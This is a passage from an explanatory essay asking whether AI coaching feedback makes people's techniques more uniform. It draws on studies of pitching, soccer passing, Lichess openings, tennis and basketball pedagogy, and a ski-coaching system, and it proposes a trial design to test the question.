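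A few successful exceptions can't show what has happened to everyone else. No study seems to have measured whether pitching mechanics have converged. A researcher could start by calculating how much the published arm angles varied between pitchers in each season since 2020, but those six or seven seasons began too late to show any convergence that came with the first wave of tracking. The research on running form described earlier doesn't show whether runners have converged, because it compared people at one time and not across decades. Golf would also be worth studying, because players have long practised with cameras and ball-tracking devices.

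As with running, the best way to pitch depends on the aim. Cedric Attias, a Toronto researcher who now works for the Seattle Mariners, used an AI model to generate a pitching motion that would put as little twisting force as possible on the elbow. The motion was remarkably similar to Rogers's delivery, according to Be Giant's *Meet the Toronto scientist helping MLB pitchers avoid career-ending elbow injuries*. Using a model to find the fastest possible pitch would presumably have produced a very different motion.

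### Convergence without AI

Players can grow more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with software, as high jumpers did with the Fosbury flop.

Rules are one such reason, because teams wouldn't take so many long shots if they were worth two points. But the three-point line had existed for more than 35 years when the share of threes began its steep rise from 28%, so the incentive it created doesn't explain the timing. The Warriors' success and the spread of analytics came at about the same time, and the league figures can't separate their effects. Even if analytics was the main cause, the crucial step was multiplying a shot's point value by its chance of going in, which coaches could have done in 1979.

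Competition for jobs could explain much of the change in pitching. Jameson Taillon, a pitcher who has had two elbow reconstructions, told theScore that players know what teams are looking for and chase it because "that is how they are going to get a job and get paid". Ron Darling, who pitched before tracking technology existed, said he would do the same today. Measurement also contributes, since teams find it easier to pay for speed when they can compare every candidate's pitches to the nearest tenth of a mile per hour.

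Recruitment can make a group more alike even if no player changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pitchers' average fastball speeds are normally distributed around 92 mph with a standard deviation of 2.5 mph. If teams replace the slowest fifth with pitchers like those who remain, the league's average rises to about 92.9 mph and the variance among pitchers falls by about 42%. Some real pitchers have also changed. Hogan Harris of the Athletics, for example, averaged 92.6 mph as a rookie in 2023 and 95.0 mph in 2026. League averages combine the two effects, so a researcher would have to follow the same players from year to year to separate them.

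Football (soccer) has a common trend that people can easily mistake for convergence. In *Harder, shorter, sharper, forward*, Carstens, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,018 matches played between 2020 and 2025 in ten men's and women's leagues in England, Spain, Germany, Italy and the United States. They divided the pitch into 50 zones and calculated, in effect, the average distance between the zones that each pass connected. This distance fell in every country. Teams also made more passes per possession and more passes under pressure from opponents.

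Carstens and colleagues call this a "sport-wide tactical convergence". But the countries moved in parallel, so the differences between them stayed about the same. Spanish teams kept the most widely spread passing in both the men's and the women's game. They were caught offside more often than teams elsewhere, with rates of 2.06 against 1.71 for men and 2.54 against 2.10 for women. The leagues grew less alike in one respect, as passes in Italy's top women's league started about four metres further forward by the end of the period, while the other leagues barely changed.

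The study can't establish what caused the shared trend. Carstens and colleagues mention tactical preferences, training, coaching and better playing surfaces, which make short passes more reliable, but they don't single one out. Imitation may also have contributed. The best men's teams already had the shortest passes, about 4% shorter by this measure than those of the weakest teams, so clubs that copied the winners would have moved toward shorter passes with or without data analysts. The lasting national differences suggest that a country's coaches and traditions can keep a style distinct even when everyone can see the same matches and buy the same data.

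### What an AI did to chess openings

Rules and recruitment matter much less on a free chess website, where anyone can play and everyone can get feedback from the same program. Chess is not a physical skill, and choosing an opening is more like choosing a shot than making one. But researchers have tried to estimate how AI feedback alone affects a whole population of chess players, which they have not done for any sport.

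Many professional chess players fear that data analysis and machine feedback make play more uniform. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, cite their warnings and surveyed strong players at 18 universities, who shared the concern. These are opinions, but Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, took measurements from Lichess, a large non-profit chess site. After a game, Lichess players can have the chess program Stockfish assess every move and show better alternatives. Stockfish is far stronger than any human. Riedl and Bogert calculate that even Magnus Carlsen at his peak could expect to win only about 12 games in 1,000 against it.

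Lichess doesn't record who asked for an analysis, so Riedl and Bogert used games against bots, where the only human player almost certainly made the request. They collected about 403,000 games by 52,251 people and classified the openings with a standard set of codes. Their measure of diversity rises as players spread their games more evenly over more openings.

Groups of players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings, with a correlation of −0.59. This correlation is strong, but it applies to groups, not individuals. Most people analysed no games, so the groups with the most feedback must have been small, and a few people's favourite openings could have shaped those groups' results. Stronger and keener players also asked for more feedback, and they might have settled on fewer openings anyway.

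To better test for a causal effect, Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the site between 2020 and 2023. They counted 24 as related to AI feedback because the release notes contained the word "analysis", and the other 18 as unrelated. They compared the diversity of openings just before and after each update, and did the same for 100 random dates. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations of daily diversity.

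| Event | 15 days before and after | 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 24 updates related to AI feedback | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 18 unrelated updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| 100 random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Diversity fell after the updates related to AI feedback and rose after the others. Riedl and Bogert conclude that the feedback caused the fall. The comparison with unrelated updates is a strength, because any change to the site might alter how people play. The random dates show no clear effect, as expected.

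The design also has weaknesses. The fall over 15 days only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.043). The updates came about every 22 days on average, so the days after one update often overlap with the days before the next. A release note that mentions "analysis" may describe a minor repair, but the estimate depends on these updates having led people to use the feedback more or differently. It is also not obvious why unrelated updates would make openings more diverse. Riedl and Bogert suggest that many of them improved puzzles and other training tools, which expose players to a wider range of positions. Together, the results are moderately good evidence that a shared AI adviser made the population's choices slightly more alike.

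The more feedback a player had received, the more likely they were to repeat an opening from their previous five games, especially if they were a strong player. Variation therefore seems to have fallen within each player's own games as well as among players.

This narrowing did not come with better play. Once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation, the feedback had no average effect on the accuracy of people's moves. Part of the reason may be that people analysed 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost. Before the correction for motivation, only feedback on losses was associated with improvement. So players can converge on a program's preferences without learning much from it. This matters for AI coaching of movement, where developers might assume that any loss of variety at least comes with better performance.

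The estimate can't be carried over to physical skills, because a pitcher's delivery is harder to copy than a chess program's move, which a player can repeat exactly in the next game. When a coach asked Thompson to throw over the top to see how hard he could throw, video showed that he had raised his arm only about four inches higher than usual.

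## Can an AI coach improve skill without prescribing one technique?

An AI coach can teach people without telling them how to move. It can score the result, change the task, or compare learners with someone who already moves much as they do. Human teachers have long used methods like these, so there is some evidence of how well the methods work and what drawbacks they have.

### Scoring results before form

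An AI tennis coach that doesn't prescribe one technique would first check where the ball landed. It would say nothing about the player's arm while the shots were good, and would look for a cause in the player's form only after a run of misses. It would therefore leave an odd technique alone as long as it worked.

In the constraints-led approach, the teacher changes the task instead of describing the movement, so that learners find a movement for themselves. Raising the net, for example, makes players hit the ball higher without the teacher mentioning the racket.

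In *Nonlinear Pedagogy* (2014), Lee, Chow and colleagues compared this approach with prescriptive teaching. They randomly assigned 24 girls aged nine or ten, all tennis beginners, to one of the two methods, and 21 finished. Each girl hit 640 forehands over four weeks. One group practised with varying nets, courts, balls and rackets, and heard instructions such as "Hit ball flight like shape of a rainbow". The other group copied a demonstrated stroke and heard cues about each of its phases.

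The prescriptive and constraints-led groups both became more accurate, with no significant difference between them. Good form did not guarantee accuracy. One girl in the prescriptive group scored a perfect 20 for form but 0 out of 6 for accuracy. The most accurate girl in the constraints-led group scored 2.0 for accuracy and only 12 for form.

Lee and colleagues also recorded the movement of the arms, trunk and racket, and used software to sort each group's strokes into clusters of similar movements.

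| Teaching | Clusters before the lessons | Just after the lessons | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints-led | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Prescriptive | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The clusters reflect both differences between girls and variation in each girl's own strokes. One girl in the constraints-led group had strokes in six of the seven clusters. The results therefore suggest, but don't clearly show, that prescription narrows technique and that the effect wears off within weeks.

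The figure of three clusters also depends on how Lee and colleagues chose it. They added clusters until the fit first stopped improving. For the prescriptive group just after the lessons, the fit got worse at four clusters but then improved again, and was best at between six and nine. Choosing the best fit overall would have given this group about as many clusters as the other.

In other trials, the constraints-led approach has usually done as well as prescriptive teaching, and sometimes better. *The Effectiveness of Linear and Nonlinear Pedagogical Approaches in Team-Invasion Ball Sports* (Bromilow, Milne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of games such as soccer and hockey. Most measures of technical skill showed no significant difference, while 34% favoured the constraints-led approach. In the four studies that measured tactical skill, it did better on 66% of measures.

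An AI coach can't judge by results alone, though. A squat has no target to hit, and a single shot can go in by luck. A pitcher may also succeed for years with a delivery that is damaging the elbow, so the AI would still have to watch for dangerous movements when the results were good.

### Varying practice on purpose

Differential learning, which the sports scientist Wolfgang Schöllhorn proposed in 1999, uses much more variation than constraints-led teaching, in which the teacher chooses changes that steer learners towards a solution. Learners try as wide a range of movements as possible and avoid repeating one exactly, and the coach does not correct their movements. The idea is that someone who tries many variations is more likely to find one that suits them.

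Serrien, Tassignon and colleagues (2018) pooled randomised trials and found that differential learning worked better than traditional practice, especially on retention tests. They warned that many of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias and that unfavourable results had probably gone unpublished. They found little or no evidence that differential learning was better than other ways of varying practice.

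*An Exploratory Meta-Analytic Review on the Empirical Evidence of Differential Learning* (Tassignon, Verschueren and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis by the same team, covers 31 experiments with 897 people. Differential learning had an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations just after training and 0.61 on retention tests, but only 12 experiments included a retention test. The estimated benefits in two experiments with similar participants, tasks and training differed more than tenfold. Tassignon and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether the method works better. They also left out measures of movement patterns, so their analysis can't show whether differential learning keeps people's techniques more varied.

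Newer trials have had encouraging but mixed results. In *Differential shooting training in youth basketball players*, Burkaitė, Figueira and colleagues (2025) assigned 37 trained players to eight weeks of ordinary or differential shooting practice. The differential group took shots with a mini handball, on one leg, from a raised platform or with one eye closed. They improved more at two-point shots and still had the gain two weeks later, but had no lasting advantage at three-pointers or in one-on-one play. Schöllhorn co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

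In *Effect of Contextual Interference and Differential Learning on Motor Skill Development*, Shamshiri, Fazeli and Nazemzadegan (2025) divided 84 basketball novices into seven groups. Those who shot from the same distance all day were the most accurate during practice, but the differential learning groups did better on a later transfer test from a new distance. With only 12 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

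Beginners may benefit most from a little variation. Caballero, Barbado and colleagues (2024), in *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning*, had novices throw a ball at a wall for two weeks. One group always aimed at the same spot, while the other three aimed at targets scattered around it, up to 20, 40 or 60 centimetres away depending on the group. All four groups started with an average error of about 11.5 centimetres. A month after training, the error was 8.0 centimetres in the 20-centimetre group and between 9.4 and 9.5 in the others. This experiment varied the target rather than the technique, and each group had at most 15 people.

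An AI coach could use these methods by choosing the next task instead of commenting on the last attempt. It could start with small variations, record which ones led to good results and widen the range as the learner improved. It would need to set limits for each skill, since shooting a basketball on one leg is fairly safe but lifting a heavy barbell that way is not.

### Comparing learners with their own best attempts

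An AI coach can also store a learner's attempts, rank them by result and show how the latest differs from the best. Fosbury's early jumps would have ranked well by this method.

The closest evidence comes from self-modelling, in which people watch edited videos of their own best performances. *The impact of self-modeling on athletic performance and self-efficacy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 244 people. Self-modelling improved performance by a moderate to large amount and made people more confident in their ability, but the improvement in performance was gone a week after training ended.

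Watching oneself doesn't seem to work better than watching an expert. *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* reports no significant difference in how well students learned from the two. Watching oneself may also have a drawback for beginners. In *Does model type influence the effectiveness of combined action observation*, Chye, Chembila Valappil and colleagues (2025) taught 28 novices a grappling move. Some watched a stick figure that reproduced their own movements, some watched one that moved like a skilled grappler, and some watched neither. The groups did not differ on any of twelve measures of movement. But those who watched themselves came to mentally organise the steps of the move less like the reference pattern, while the other two groups came to organise them more like it.

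A learner's best attempt may also have been partly luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in a learner's results, then on average it accounts for half the gap between their best attempt and their usual one. Averaging several good attempts reduces this problem, but it doesn't help a learner discover a technique they have never tried, which is a good reason to combine this kind of reference with varied practice.

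### Choosing the nearest of several experts

Beginners who have not yet made a good attempt need someone else's for comparison. An AI coach can keep each expert's recordings separate, rather than averaging them, and compare each learner with the expert who moves most like them.

The earlier illustration with two expert styles, at +2 and −2, suggests that giving each style its own band could preserve much more of the variation among learners. With 80% of learners in one style and 20% in the other, a single pooled band cut the variance from 2.81 to about 1.16. If each style had its own band, extending one standard deviation on either side, and learners again changed just enough to pass, the variance would fall only to about 2.69.

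Hirano, Yoshihara and colleagues, in *Reference-based Positive Ski Coaching using Foot Pressure and MLLMs*, describe a 2026 system for alpine skiing that chooses its reference in this way. They assume that skiers can achieve fast times with different high-level techniques, which makes fixed rules hard to write. Cameras are awkward on a ski slope, so the system uses insoles. Each has 16 pressure channels and a motion sensor, and records 50 times a second.

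The training data come from recordings of skiers with coaches' comments. A language model labelled each comment by what the coach said about the inner ski, the outer ski, the hips, the shoulders and the distribution of weight. Hirano and colleagues then paired each flawed turn with up to three better ones. Each better turn was in the same speed category, came from a skier with stronger race results, and was correct in at least one respect where the flawed turn was faulty. Among the turns that qualified, they chose those with motion-sensor readings most similar to the flawed turn's. A language model then learned from these pairs to produce the coach's correction.

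To create praise, the researchers swapped the two turns in each pair and had a language model reverse the comment. For example, advice to bend the inside leg more became praise for bending it more smoothly. In use, the system compares a skier's latest turn with their own earlier one to find something to praise, and with an expert's to find something to correct. It delivers the praise and correction through earphones after about three seconds.

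Hirano and colleagues evaluated the system by comparing its comments with those in the dataset. They used a language model to check whether the two sets made the same points about the same parts of the body. For corrections, the reference was the most similar recording from the most skilled group of skiers. The system scored 47.5 with this reference and 40.4 without it. For praise, it scored 42.5 with a reference and 39.1 without one. A general video model with no training on skiing scored 13.3 for corrections and 24.0 for praise.

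These scores show that a reference helps the system imitate coaches, but not that the nearest expert is a better reference than any other, because Hirano and colleagues did not test a fixed or randomly chosen expert. The training may also weaken the link between the reference and the advice, because the corrections for a flawed turn come from the same coach's comment whichever expert is used as the reference. The choice of expert can therefore affect which faults the system mentions, but it has little effect on how the system tells the skier to fix them.

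No trial has yet tested whether skiers learn from the system, although Hirano and colleagues plan one. The insoles provide little information about the arms and none about the poles or the shape of the course. Swapping the turns also left few examples in which a beginner is praised. Hirano and colleagues suggest phrasing advice in terms of the equipment, such as "make the ski bend", which would leave skiers more freedom than an instruction about posture.

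A coach that matches each learner to the nearest expert needs recordings of many experts. If one expert in ten uses a certain technique, a developer has to record 29 experts to have a 95% chance of including one who uses it. Ito regards finding a matching expert for every attempt as a practical barrier, which is one reason AIDE works without one. The nearest expert may also be the wrong one, because a beginner's clumsy first attempts may not show which technique would suit them.

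### Wider error bands, less feedback and human judgement

Widening an error band is the simplest of these changes. Suppose learners' techniques are normally distributed around the centre of the band, and everyone outside it changes just enough to get in. A band of one standard deviation on either side leaves 52% of the original variance, and a band of two leaves 92%. With five independent measures, widening every band from one standard deviation to two raises the share of expert movements that pass all five from 15% to 79%.

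Wide bands can reduce precision. *Effects of online-bandwidth visual feedback on unilateral force control capabilities* describes an experiment in which young women tried to hold a steady force while a screen showed a band of 5% or 10% around the target. The narrower band made the non-dominant hand more accurate at the higher of two forces, but made no difference to the dominant hand. The women could see the band throughout, so the result doesn't show what they learned.

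Developers can keep strict limits on movements that are likely to cause injury, such as landing on stiff legs, and relax the rest. They can also adjust the band to each learner. *Reduced Brain Complexity During the Execution of a Sequential Arm Movement* set the standard for positive feedback at the median of each person's recent errors, so that about half of their attempts met it. Such a band tightens as people improve, but it should apply to the result, because a band on a joint angle would still pull everyone towards the same angle.

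An AI coach can also comment less as a learner's skill grows, because a fixed reference becomes less useful as people improve. The experiments on reduced feedback don't show clearly whether people learn more that way. Faults could also go unnoticed, so the coach should keep measuring even when it says nothing.

A human teacher can interpret the data and decide that an unusual movement is fine, but only if they are free to overrule the software. The teachers in Giglio and colleagues' surgical trial did not have that freedom. Teachers also have their own preferences about technique, and a system that needs a teacher does little for people who can't get one.

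### The case for a standard technique

Beginners don't know which movements are dangerous, so even researchers who favour exploration take precautions. In *Different pedagogical approaches to motor imagery both demonstrate individualized movement patterns*, Lindsay, Komar and colleagues (2023) taught 14 people the power clean, in which a lifter pulls a barbell up to the shoulders. To reduce the risk of injury, they had an international-level coach demonstrate the lift to everyone first and limited the weight to 30 kilograms.

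The same study suggests that a standard may restrict people less than its critics fear. One group imagined lifting while listening to recorded exact descriptions of the ideal technique, and the other while listening to recorded comparisons, such as jumping straight up. Both groups explored different movements to a similar extent, and more than half of each group's lifts followed a barbell path that the researchers classed as sub-optimal. The study was small and not randomised, and nobody corrected the participants' lifts, whereas an AI coach would.

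A fixed standard also makes assessment more consistent. When a research assistant and an expert coach used Lee and colleagues' checklist to score the same 40 forehands, their agreement was 0.938, where 1 is perfect. Learners can see in advance what an examiner will look for, and the examiner has less room for favouritism. In gymnastics and similar activities, form is much of the goal. In tennis, though, consistent assessment is not enough, because the checklist gave full marks to a girl who could not hit the target.

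Hirano and colleagues point out that many learners make do with mirrors, videos of themselves and recordings of professionals. For people with no teacher, these are usually the alternative to an AI coach, rather than a human coach who respects their individual style. Someone who copies a famous player is also following one person's technique, and gets no warning when they copy it badly. A cheap AI coach that teaches one sound technique could help such a person a great deal, even if it made them move more like its other users.

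Too much choice can also burden novices. Their attempts already vary a lot, and Shamshiri and colleagues cite theories that adding too much variation at this stage can hinder learning. The results from Caballero and colleagues are consistent with these theories. A reasonable compromise is to give beginners one safe technique as a default, tell them that others exist, and stop enforcing the default once they get good results.

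### A study that could detect narrowing

None of the trials described so far randomly assigned people to an AI coach and then measured how much their techniques differed months later. Such a trial is feasible. Basketball free throws would suit it, because the result is easy to score and several techniques work.

Researchers would randomly assign novices to an AI coach, a human coach or practice alone. The human group would need a dozen or more coaches, since a single coach might narrow technique as much as a single program. Ideally, the AI group would use at least two products with different reference techniques, so that researchers could distinguish narrowing among one product's users from narrowing across the population.

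The researchers would record the whole movement, including the fingers, before training, just after it and six months later, with no feedback during the tests. *Comparison of Effects of Implicit versus Explicit Learning of a Novel Skill* (Garnaas and van den Tillaar, 2024) reports on 44 young gymnasts who were taught a front flip by one of two methods. Neither group kept its level over six months without practice, so learners in the free-throw trial should keep playing without a coach during the six months and log how much they play.

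Each person would take at least ten shots per test. The researchers would then calculate the variance of the learners' averages and subtract a tenth of the within-person variance, so that steadier shooting would not be mistaken for narrowing. In the earlier example, among-person variance fell to 32 with practice alone and to 18 with an AI coach, and within-person variance was 36. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with ten shots per person, the trial would need about 125 people in each group, whereas Lee and colleagues had ten.

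If one group is more skilled than another, that alone may make its techniques more or less varied, so researchers should compare the groups at equal accuracy. Selecting only the people who became accurate could make the groups incomparable, because different kinds of people might succeed under each coaching method. It would be better to have everyone practise until they reach the same success rate, and to report separately on those who never do.

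The trial should also measure outcomes that the AI coach does not score, such as shoulder pain and how well people shoot when tired or over a defender's raised hand. If the coach scored only the elbow and knee, the researchers could check whether wrist and finger movements also became less varied.

The worry would gain strong support if, six months later, the AI-coached group's technique varied clearly less than that of both other groups at the same accuracy, and the group did worse on the unscored qualities. If their technique varied less but they also had fewer injuries or coped better with a defender, the narrowing would probably be for the better.

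Several results could count against the worry that AI coaching narrows technique. The human-coached group might have become just as uniform, or the AI-coached group might have regained its variety after six months. The groups might also never have differed, but that would count only if the trial could rule out a loss of, say, a quarter of the variance. With 125 people in each group it could not, because chance alone could easily make one group's variance a quarter lower than another's. Ruling out a loss that small would take several hundred people in each group.
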